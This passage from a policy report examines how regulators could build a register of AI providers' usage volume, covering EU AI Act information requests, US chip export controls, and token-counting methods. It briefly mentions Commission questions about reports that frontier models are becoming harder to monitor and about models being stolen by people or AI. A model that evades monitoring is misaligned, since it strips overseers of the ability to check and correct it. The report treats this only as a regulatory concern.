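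The Omnibus moved the start of these rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028. Article 49 doesn't require those systems to register unless they also fall under Annex III, so much of medical AI will stay out of the database. Most systems already on the market before the rules start will also stay out until their designs change significantly.

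The database will be more complete if providers must register even the systems they decide aren't high-risk, a requirement that was disputed during the drafting of the Omnibus. A provider can decide this about a system in one of the eight areas, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The original Act requires the provider to register anyway. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal for the amendment, would have removed that requirement and let companies keep themselves out of the database by their own judgment. The requirement appears to have survived, since its removal isn't among the eleven changes that the *Digital Omnibus on AI* guide records in the final law.

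### What is missing

The table compares what a register would need with what providers already have to record or report under the Act.

| Item | Collected? | From whom | How often | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | All providers, through the training summary | Once per model, with updates | Public |
| Training compute | Yes | Providers of models above 10^25 operations; most others if asked | Once per model, or on request | Confidential |
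| Energy | Partly: energy for training, and computing for a sample task on the Code's form | Most providers, if asked | On request | Confidential |
| Users | Only if the Commission asks | Providers it is considering for designation | No schedule | Confidential |
| Tokens processed for customers | No | Nobody | Never | Nothing to publish |
| Volume by domain | No | Nobody | Never | Nothing to publish |
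| Accuracy by domain | No | Nobody | Never | Nothing to publish |

The last three rows are empty, and the row for users is nearly empty. The Act's data could therefore support a cost-recovery fee if company accounts were used to measure size, but not a corrective charge or a division of damages by market share.

### The information requests of August 2026

Under Article 91, the Commission may request any information beyond the standard documentation that it needs to check whether a provider complies with the Act. It first used this power on August 24, 2026.

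Sources disagree about the date of the AI Office's first requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and adds that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) gives the same date. A law-firm note on Mondaq gives August 29, which can't be right, because two outlets had reported the requests on August 26. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. August 29 was a Saturday, and Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions that she posted about enforcement of the Act that weekend.

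One group of recipients developed the most advanced models. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), Virkkunen said that the Commission wanted to know how these developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they respond to outside safety recommendations. The Commission also asked how they monitor a model's use after release. The other group, companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright, had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

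It isn't clear how many companies were in each group. Euractiv counts more than 30 in the copyright group alone, while Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quotes a spokesman's figure of more than 30 companies in all, in the US, Europe and Asia. The spokesman's figure is probably safer. The groups may also overlap, since Mätzler describes the safety questions as additional ones for providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission hasn't named the recipients. According to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, the Commission said that these were only simple requests and that talks with all the companies were continuing.

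The question about monitoring matters most for a volume register. To answer it well, a provider might describe what it logs, how long it keeps the logs, and how it searches them for misuse. It would compile a volume return from the same records, so the AI Office may learn which providers can count their use by field, even if it doesn't ask for the counts. The public accounts of the requests don't mention tokens, user numbers or accuracy.

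Neither the Commission nor any recipient appears to have published a reply. Providers are legally required to answer, but Euractiv reports that the Commission would repeat an unanswered request before considering a fine. In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about recent safety incidents. Uuk reports that it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Even if dangerous behavior is becoming harder to monitor, usage isn't necessarily becoming harder to count, because a provider can bill for tokens without understanding what the model did with them.

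The Omnibus gave the AI Office similar powers over some finished products. According to Mondaq, the office now supervises AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can request information about these systems, inspect premises and interview people. A model provider's own chatbot would fall into the first group, and the provider probably has a better count of the chatbot's users than of the people who use its model through other companies' apps.

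Staffing limits how far the AI Office could use these powers to build a register by correspondence. Soares reports that 34 people work on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on AI safety. They could read 30 letters about copyright, but collecting consistently counted volume figures from the same companies every quarter would take more work. It would also require fixed definitions, which individual letters can't easily provide.

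### Reusing the data for fees or lawsuits

The Act already requires companies and the Commission to publish some information that can help a fee office or a claimant identify providers, such as the training summaries and the list of models with systemic risk. Confidential information is harder to reuse. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary for their work under the Act, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. A provider's token volume in each field would almost certainly count as confidential, since a rival could use it to see which markets were worth entering.

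The Act allows some information sharing for its own purposes. According to the Future of Life Institute, if a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model inside, the AI Office must supply it. The Commission can also exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, but only under an agreement that protects it. New York's office would need such an agreement before the Commission could share a provider's file.

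Unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, the AI Act has no supervisory fee, and the AI Office's request for 38 more staff depends on the EU's 2027 budget. If the AI Office asked a provider for its monthly token count to check whether the company's monitoring could cope with the traffic, Article 91 would require it to state the legal basis and purpose of the request. If the Commission later used the count to calculate a fee, the provider could object that it had supplied the count for a safety check, which is a different purpose from charging fees.

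EU courts would probably take that objection seriously. In a 1992 competition case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that when companies had given the Commission information in its own proceedings, national authorities couldn't use it as evidence in theirs, although it could prompt them to open an inquiry. The AI Act doesn't expressly forbid every kind of reuse within the Commission, so the outcome is uncertain. A legislature that wants a volume-based fee should still create a separate return for it, or at least state in law that the fee office may use data collected under the AI Act.

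The limits on using this information in lawsuits are stricter. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a provider facing formal proceedings that could end in a fine can ask to see the Commission's file, which might include information from its competitors. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the unredacted documents, and they may use them only in those proceedings or in related administrative or court proceedings about the application of the AI Act. If provider A's lawyers found provider B's usage figures in the file, they couldn't use them in a separate damages case to argue that B had the larger market share and should pay more.

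The August requests came before any formal proceedings, so these rules on access to the file don't cover the replies. Article 78 protects the replies instead, and neither set of rules gives an injured person a right to see them.

The AI Act's confidentiality rules bind authorities and the people who help them, and don't prevent a court from ordering a provider to hand over its own copy of a document. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive provides for such orders. The Act's most useful contribution to liability may be that it requires companies to document how they built and tested a model before anyone sues. That documentation would be of little use to a claimant who needs to know the provider's market share, since the Act doesn't require the provider to record it.

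## What export controls already supply

The U.S. government doesn't require AI developers to document their models as the EU does, but its export controls on AI chips regularly give it data. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licenses, can see who bought restricted chips abroad, how many they bought and where the chips went. It doesn't learn how many tokens the chips processed, and it knows little about chips that stay in the United States.

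### What a license application records

Exporters apply on a standard form. Under eCFR's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 748*, the official instructions, the exporter gives the names and addresses of the purchaser, any intermediary, the company receiving the goods, and the end user if different. The exporter also gives the model number, quantity and price, and must describe the end use in more detail than just "research".

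Suppose an American supplier wants to sell 2,000 Nvidia chips to a cloud company in Jakarta, a sale that has needed a license since November 2026. The application would name both companies and might say that the buyer will rent computing power to Indonesian banks. If the banks later doubled their use of a chatbot that runs on those chips, nobody would have to tell the bureau.

Sales to China involve more paperwork. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licenses for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips going to China. It now decides case by case, and an applicant must supply:

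- the number of units of the same chip that it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States;
- evidence that the computing power sent to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received in that chip;
- a list of the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, meaning customers who would rent the chips over a network;
- a description of how the buyer checks its customers and secures its building;
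- confirmation from an independent American laboratory, which may test a sample, that the chips perform as described.

The first item is unusual because domestic sales need no license, so the bureau has no other record of them. But it is a total for one chip and doesn't name the American buyers. The list of remote users is closer to what a usage register needs, because it identifies the companies that intend to run software on the chips, not only the chips' owner. However, it doesn't have to include how much they will use the chips.

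### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

For years the bureau held that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 opinion, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could therefore rent them from a data center in another country.

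The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that opening on November 19. (The rule uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI", following a recent executive order.) A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides companies based in China or other restricted countries with more than 12 million units of computing power, measured as "total processing performance", or TPP.

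A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports. The limit doesn't depend on how much the chips are used, so a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s and leaves them idle is over it, while one that runs 700 day and night is under it.

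The rule creates three kinds of records. One is information the supplier must obtain on how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data center won't provide it, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). These records normally stay with the companies unless the bureau asks for them.

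A second set of records covers chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. These shipments now need a license unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, in which case the exporter files a monthly report instead. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the report's contents as the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Exporters must file by the first business day of the following month, so the first reports were due on December 1. Of the filings required by U.S. export law, these reports are closest in form to the regular return that a provider register would need, but they cover shipments rather than usage.

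The third kind of record covers recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. A supplier can avoid the license requirement if the computing serves only such a system and the supplier tells the bureau who the customer is and how much TPP the customer gets. This tells the bureau what the chips are for, which is a very crude form of domain data. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies to confirm that the exception exists before relying on it, because, according to the rule's introduction, data centers serving these systems will need a license after 90 days.

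None of this confirms where the chips are a year later. Officials can visit buyers to check, but they can't visit every site, and neither of the 2026 rules appears to require chips to report their own location. Malaysia may end up with better data than the United States. Its trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Power use is a better guide to activity than shipping records, because a busy chip draws more power than an idle one.

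The November rule may also change. The bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and its legal authority is open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

### Earlier attempts to make developers report

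Between 2023 and 2025 the Biden administration tried four times to collect more than export licenses provide.

| Measure | What it covered | Ever in force? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Large training runs, safety tests and big computing clusters | Yes, for about 15 months | President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
| Proposed rule on cloud customers, January 2024 | Identity of foreign customers, and large models they trained | No | The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have finalized it |
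| Proposed rule on developer reports, September 2024 | Quarterly reports on training runs and clusters | No | It lapsed in practice when Trump revoked the 2023 order |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips and some model weights | Never enforced | The Commerce Department formally rescinded it in November 2026 |

The 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government survey industry for national defense. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the resulting models, and their safety test results. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The Commerce Department received some answers through a pilot survey in early 2024.

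The September 2024 proposal would have turned that survey into something much like a register. Each quarter, a company would have notified the Bureau of Industry and Security if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. It would also have reported any cluster it had, or planned to have within six months, that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had fast enough connections between its machines. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies. The questions were about training, security and dangerous capabilities, so a developer could have answered them fully without saying how many customers it had.

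The proposal on cloud customers came closer to recording use. American cloud companies would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do, and report any that trained a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. The reports would not have covered American customers or anyone who rented chips only to run a finished model. The identity checks were based on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so revoking Biden's order removed the basis for the training reports but not for the checks.

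The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but left it on the books for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says this left companies unsure whether parts of the rule still applied. Lawfare incorrectly says Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office. The rule's control on model weights, the parameter files needed to run a model, has now been removed too. Had the government enforced that control, exporters would have needed licenses to send certain closed models' weights abroad, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would have had a record of where copies were.

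The 2023 order's reporting duty was also easy to undo. Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office, according to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026). A duty to report usage volumes would be safer in a statute, which a president can't revoke alone.

### Early access and the withdrawal of two models

The federal government now sees some models before release under the "voluntary framework" set up by Order 14409 in June 2026. The order directs security agencies to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to a first group of "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director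 of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it.

Ten days after signing that order, the administration used export controls much more forcefully. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both from all customers. This was probably the only practical way to comply quickly, since a company selling access online usually knows a customer's email address and payment details but not their citizenship. About two weeks later, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the department let a list of named organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026)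 reports that the department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and the models returned on July 1.

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the department's order as stretching laws on the transfer of technology to cover the mere use of a model. If that reading held, every foreign user's session could count as an export, and the record-keeping rules for exporters might apply to it. The government could then demand logs of foreign use, which a usage register would need, without any new statute. But the order lasted less than three weeks, so it is weak support for such a broad reading, and the logs would still leave out American users.

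According to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, said the administration would probably use export controls again against a company that doesn't "cooperate". The administration has also made requests without a formal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that in late June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to government-approved partners.

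The White House has not published the framework, so it is hard to say exactly what information the government now receives. The White House reviewed the text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models it covered or whether companies could share them with other governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal testing unit, to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs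 AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Even a published framework would probably do little for a volume register. The government examines a model before its release, when it has no ordinary customers and so no usage to report. The tests concern cyberattacks, so they don't measure accuracy by domain, and neither do the EU's safety reports. The framework also leaves out open models, whose use is the hardest to count.

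### Why chip data don't show use

A chip count, like any measure of capacity, sets only a loose ceiling on the number of tokens processed. For example, 750 H100s, roughly the November limit, can together do about 1.5 × 10^18 operations a second. Running a model that needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, they could in theory process 19 trillion tokens in a 30-day month.

Chips that generate text often run far below their top speed, partly because they wait for data from memory. At a tenth of full speed, the same chips would process 1.9 trillion tokens. At that speed, with a model that needs ten times as many operations per token, they would process 190 billion. If the owner spent the month training a new model, they would process no tokens for customers, but the license file would look the same in every case.

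The file also lists the wrong company for a provider register. It identifies the buyer of the chips, which is often a cloud company that rents them to several AI providers and to businesses running downloaded models. If a cloud company in Singapore owns 10,000 chips and splits them between Mistral's models and Alibaba's, the bureau has one entry, for the cloud company. Dividing damages according to chip purchases would charge the cloud company for harm its customers caused.

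The biggest gap is domestic. A provider that buys its chips in Texas, runs them there and serves customers worldwide may never file a chip license application. Chips from Chinese makers such as Huawei are also mostly outside the licensing system, so even a complete set of American licenses would cover only part of the world's computing power.

### What Epoch AI's estimates add

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, fills some of these gaps with public estimates. It estimates chip sales, including domestic sales and Huawei's chips, from sources such as company accounts and analysts' figures. It uses satellite images, building permits and company announcements to study data centers. For example, it can estimate from the cooling equipment on a roof how much heat the building must get rid of, and so how much power the computers inside can draw.

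Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (September 2026) lists Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest operating site, with about 946 megawatts of power capacity for its computers. Export licenses would not show this site because it is in the United States. Epoch also estimated in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, a register would have to update its capacity figures often.

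Epoch's estimates are most useful for finding companies that a register has missed and for judging whether a reported volume is physically possible. They are less suited to setting fees, because a company could reasonably contest a fee based on a count of cooling fans, and Epoch has no power to inspect the building or demand its records. Like the license data, Epoch's figures also combine training with inference.

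### Who may see the license data

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps most of the government's chip data from the public. Section 1761(h) requires the government to withhold license applications, licenses, and information that companies file under reporting rules, which should include the new monthly reports. The government must withhold these even when someone files a freedom of information request, unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest.

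Congressional committees with jurisdiction can obtain the information, and federal agencies can share it for licensing and enforcement. The act doesn't appear to give state regulators a similar right, so New York's office would need the secretary to approve a release before it could compare a company's disclosure statement with its licenses. A person suing an AI provider would also need that approval to get the government's copy, though a court could probably order the exporter to produce its own.

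A register could avoid most of these difficulties by having providers report directly how much computing capacity they own or rent and how much of it serves customers. The first figure is close to the computing-capacity field that McKernon and colleagues proposed in 2024. The second would be new, and providers could calculate it from their scheduling records, which show what each group of chips was doing and when.

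## Counting inference volume

Providers that bill by the token already count their models' use. The hard part is getting two companies' counts to mean the same thing.

### What the large vendors record

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and rates how close each one is to use. The ratings are based largely on the technical documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service as of May 2026. All four count input and output tokens for every request, count cached tokens and hidden reasoning separately, and record which customer account sent the request. Ansari concludes that companies could comply fairly soon if a regulator required this kind of token accounting.

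Location records are weaker because they show the region where a request entered the system and where the company routed it, but not which chips ran it. Anthropic gives customers only two location options, "us" and "global", and OpenAI's standard service has no region-by-region monitoring. None of the companies reports the energy used by individual requests.

A rating of "currently deployable" means only that the technology is in commercial use at a major provider. Ansari finds that the ratings hold if the company running the model cooperates, and that none of the twenty methods is adequate against a state-level operator determined to cheat. The ratings cover only commercial services, not models that people download and run themselves.

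Providers keep some of the underlying records only briefly. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and some customers have arranged for it to keep none. Google's standard period is 90 days. A provider should therefore finalize its token totals every month, since it may not be able to reconstruct them at the end of the year. It can do this without keeping the text of conversations.

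### Choosing a unit

Even a token count depends on which tokens are included. Suppose the supermarket's recipe app switches to a model that reasons before it answers. Of the 400 input tokens, 300 are standing instructions that the provider has already processed and cached (stored for reuse). The model writes 600 tokens of reasoning, which the cook never sees, and then an answer of 150 tokens. The provider could truthfully report 150 tokens for the answer alone, 250 with the 100 new input tokens, 850 with the reasoning as well, or 1,150 with the cached input too.

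*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that providers mostly meter these four kinds of token separately. Cached tokens are the cheapest because the provider skips most of the computation, and reasoning tokens cost the provider the most.

| Unit | What it tracks | How companies meter it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | New text the model reads | Per request, for billing | A long document counts heavily even if the answer is one word |
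| Output tokens | Text the model writes for the customer | Per request, for billing | Wordy models look busier |
| Reasoning tokens | Hidden working | Per request, on a separate line | They rise if a developer makes the model think longer |
| Cached tokens | Text the model has already processed | Per request, at a discount | Agents send the same text again and again |
| Requests | Calls to the model | Per account, partly to enforce usage limits | A one-line question and a 300-page contract each count as one |
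| Users | People or accounts | From logins, by week or by month | One business account can serve a million people |
| Computing time | Hours that chips spend on inference | Internal scheduling records | An hour on a new chip does more than an hour on an old one |
| Revenue | What customers pay | Company accounts | Free use counts as zero, and prices vary widely |

A return should give all four token counts and use new input plus visible output as its headline figure, which is 250 tokens in the recipe example. Because this figure leaves out reasoning tokens, a provider can't double its apparent size by making its model reason for longer. But the figure is a poor measure of how much computing the provider did, so anyone who wants to compare usage with chip capacity will also need the other two counts.

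Usage reports should list requests separately from tokens, because people act on answers. If a model gives a nurse the wrong dose, the harm is much the same whether the answer is 20 tokens long or 2,000. The number of requests is therefore often a better basis than the number of tokens for a corrective charge or a liability rule. But request counts are a poor measure on their own, because an app can split one question into ten requests or put ten questions into one.

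Computing time is hard to compare between companies. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and an hour on one isn't equivalent to an hour on another. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company also treats its computing as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost between training, research and serving customers.

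Revenue is the easiest figure to check because auditors already look at it, but the revenue earned for a given volume can differ greatly from one provider to another. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability. Suppose two providers each process a trillion tokens in a month, one at $5 per million tokens and the other at 50 cents. The first earns $5 million and the second $500,000, so the first has 91% of their combined revenue but half of their combined volume.

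Revenue also changes at a different rate from volume. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its cost of serving customers was 2.3 times as high. Neither ratio shows how many more tokens it processed, because the price and the cost of producing a token both changed.

### What companies publish by choice

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has regularly published token counts. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), a May announcement, reports more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across the company's products, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that.

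Alphabet also gives a narrower figure for its API, the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. The API handled 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 (Google, 2025), 16 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Google, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*), and about 22 billion in the second (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). The latest figure, from October 28, is nearly 32 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

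In May, Google's API handled about 19 billion tokens a minute, or roughly 820 trillion in a 30-day month, about a quarter of its total. The rest presumably came mostly from Google's own products, such as the Gemini app and the AI answers in its search engine.

The choice between the two figures can greatly change a comparison. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said that its API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 650 trillion a month. That was almost the same as the volume of Google's API in the first quarter. It was about a fifth of Google's total in May, but only because that total includes Google's own chatbot while OpenAI's figure excludes ChatGPT.

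OpenAI publishes user counts for ChatGPT, which had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 29, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). Alphabet says the Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users. Someone who opens an app once in a month counts towards the monthly figure but only one of that month's weekly figures, so the gap between the two services is wider than the difference between these figures.

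Large customers make user counts even less informative. Google says more than 375 of its cloud customers each processed over a trillion tokens in the past year. Each would count as only one business user under the EU AI Act's test.

### What Demirer and colleagues found

The best independent evidence comes from marketplaces where many providers sell access. Demirer and colleagues used data from OpenRouter, which passes requests to hundreds of models, and checked many of the findings against usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and one at Amazon.

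The company that trains a model is its creator, which a register would call a provider. An inference provider runs the model on its own computers, and an aggregator such as OpenRouter may sit between the inference provider and the customer. During 2025, the number of creators on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 and the number of inference providers from 27 to 90. Some open models each had more than 20 inference providers.

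Market shares changed quickly. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. The ten most-used models at the time of the study had held only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier. An annual return would hide these changes and mislead a court that needed to know who supplied the market in March. Monthly totals, filed every quarter, would avoid this with little extra work.

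The study also suggests that counting customers exaggerates how evenly firms spread their use. By mid-2025 about half of firms used more than one model in a given month, but most of those sent over 90% of their tokens to a single one. A firm that sends 95% of its tokens to one provider and tries out two others would count as a customer of all three.

The authors estimated how token use responds to price, mainly from daily price differences between companies running the same model. The elasticity was just above one, so a company that cuts its price by 10% sells slightly more than 10% more tokens in the short run. Its revenue hardly changes while its volume rises, which is another reason not to use revenue as a substitute for volume. The authors call the estimates preliminary because they couldn't fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price.

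OpenRouter is too small to stand in for a register. It served more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025. Google reported that its API alone processed 10 billion tokens a minute in the last quarter of that year, which is about 100 trillion a week. OpenRouter's data also exclude chatbots that people use directly, and its customers are mostly developers who want to switch between models easily, so they probably use more open models than other businesses do.

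### Rules for the difficult counts

Providers split text into tokens with different software, called tokenizers, so the same page can come to more tokens at one provider than at another. A provider that changes its tokenizer can also report a jump in volume even if use has not changed. The register's office could publish a fixed sample of text in several languages, with some computer code, and have each registrant report how many tokens its tokenizer produces from it. The office could then convert each provider's volume to characters and compare them. If a sample of a million characters comes to 250,000 tokens at provider A and 320,000 at provider B, a trillion tokens represent 4 trillion characters at A but only about 3.1 trillion at B.

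Calculating the conversion from the sample would take each provider a few minutes per tokenizer. The conversion would be wrong for a provider whose customers' text is unlike the sample, for instance because most of them write in Hindi, which takes far more tokens than English with some tokenizers. Images, audio and video would need their own units.

Double counting is a bigger problem. If the recipe app reaches its model through an aggregator and a cloud company, then the app, the aggregator, the cloud company and the model's developer could each record the same 550 tokens, and adding up all four records would give 2,200. Sales through other companies can make up much of a large provider's revenue. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, or about $2.16 billion, went through Amazon and Google, which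 bill the customers themselves.

The rule proposed earlier for cloud companies works here too. The developer reports all use of its model, including resales, and the host supplies the resale figure. Aggregators and apps report nothing unless they run a model themselves. The developer should list direct and resold volume on separate lines so that the office can compare the resold figure with the host's own records.

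A drawback of this rule is that cloud companies have to give sales data to a supplier that may also be a competitor. They must already share some of it, because they collect the money and pass most of it on. Reuters calculates that they kept about 16 cents of every dollar of sales made through them. A developer might still find it hard to get the figures from a foreign host under an old contract, so the law should require the host to supply them.

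Agents inflate token counts because models don't retain earlier steps of a task, so the software usually resends the whole history at each step. Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and reads 1,000 tokens of new material at each of 50 steps. The software sends 1,375,000 tokens in total, about 26 times the 52,000 tokens of distinct text. If the headline figure covered only new input and visible output, the provider would report the 1,323,000 repeated tokens on the line for cached tokens, as long as it had cached them.

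A weakness of counting cached tokens separately from new ones is that two providers doing identical work could report different volumes because one keeps its caches for longer. OpenAI's caches normally expire after five to ten minutes without use, though they last longer for some newer models. If an agent waits an hour for a colleague's approval, the model may have to process the whole history again, and those tokens will count as new.

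Agents also make usage volume a poor guide to how many people use a model. OpenAI reports weekly users and token use separately for its coding agent, Codex (Fortune, 2026). One Codex user can consume more tokens in an afternoon than someone who chats with a model does in a month. A return could have a separate line for requests in which the customer gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a program for editing files. Providers can identify these requests because each one lists the tools. The line would overstate the use of agents, since it would also count requests from ordinary chatbots with a search button.

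Providers should report use as internal, on the separate line proposed earlier, if nobody outside the company receives the output. The AI answers in Google's search engine and use through free accounts are therefore customer use, even though nobody pays for them. An Anthropic engineer's use of Claude to write code is internal. Internal use may be large, since less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. However, most of the rest was for training and research, not all of which involves running finished models.

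Some tokens are not clearly customer or internal use. Many providers run a second, smaller model to check prompts for signs of misuse, and nobody outside the company reads its output. Counting these tokens as internal is simple, but the customer figure then omits computing done only because of customers. This omission seems acceptable in a measure of how much people use a model.

Downloaded models leave the largest gap in the count. Any company that sells access to one should report the tokens it processes, by model, once it passes a minimum size. There is no count to collect when a business runs a model internally or a person runs one on a laptop. The number of downloads is a bad substitute, because a single copy might serve millions of people or sit unused. The office could publish a rough estimate of this use, but it should not add the estimate to any registrant's volume.

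This rule understates the use of open models. They accounted for less than 30% of tokens on OpenRouter throughout the period that Demirer and colleagues studied, but that figure covers only tokens processed by a host, whether paid or free. The true share could be higher or lower, depending on how much businesses run in-house and how much OpenRouter's customers differ from other users.

Providers can assign a request to a country in at least three ways, by where the customer is billed, where the user is, or where the chips are. Chip location is the worst choice, since a provider can move work between data centers within seconds and often doesn't record exactly where it ran. Billing country is the most practical basis for business customers because companies already divide sales by country for their accounts. Anthropic, for example, attributes nearly two-thirds of its 2025 sales to the United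 States in its filing. For a provider's own chatbot, the user's approximate location is better, because many users pay nothing and have no billing address.

This method would assign some usage to the wrong country. If a Berlin company's app is popular in Brazil, all of its Brazilian use would count as German. Consumers can also hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

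### How the EU counts users

The EU has the most experience regulating online services by reported usage. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly active recipients in the EU every six months. A service with at least 45 million can be designated "very large", and must then undergo yearly outside audits and assess the risks it creates for society.

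An active recipient is, roughly, a person who uses the service at least once in the month. Under recital 77 of the act, someone who uses both the website and the app should count once where possible. Companies don't have to track people to avoid counting them twice, and they may leave out bots if they can do so without extra tracking. A person who asks one question a month therefore counts the same as a person who asks a hundred a day.

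On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to be designated under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* says that all three services had declared that they met the threshold. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly recipients for the six months to March 31, more than three times the threshold, according to Search Engine Journal. Roblox had estimated 46.6 million, so a slightly different counting method could have put it below the threshold.

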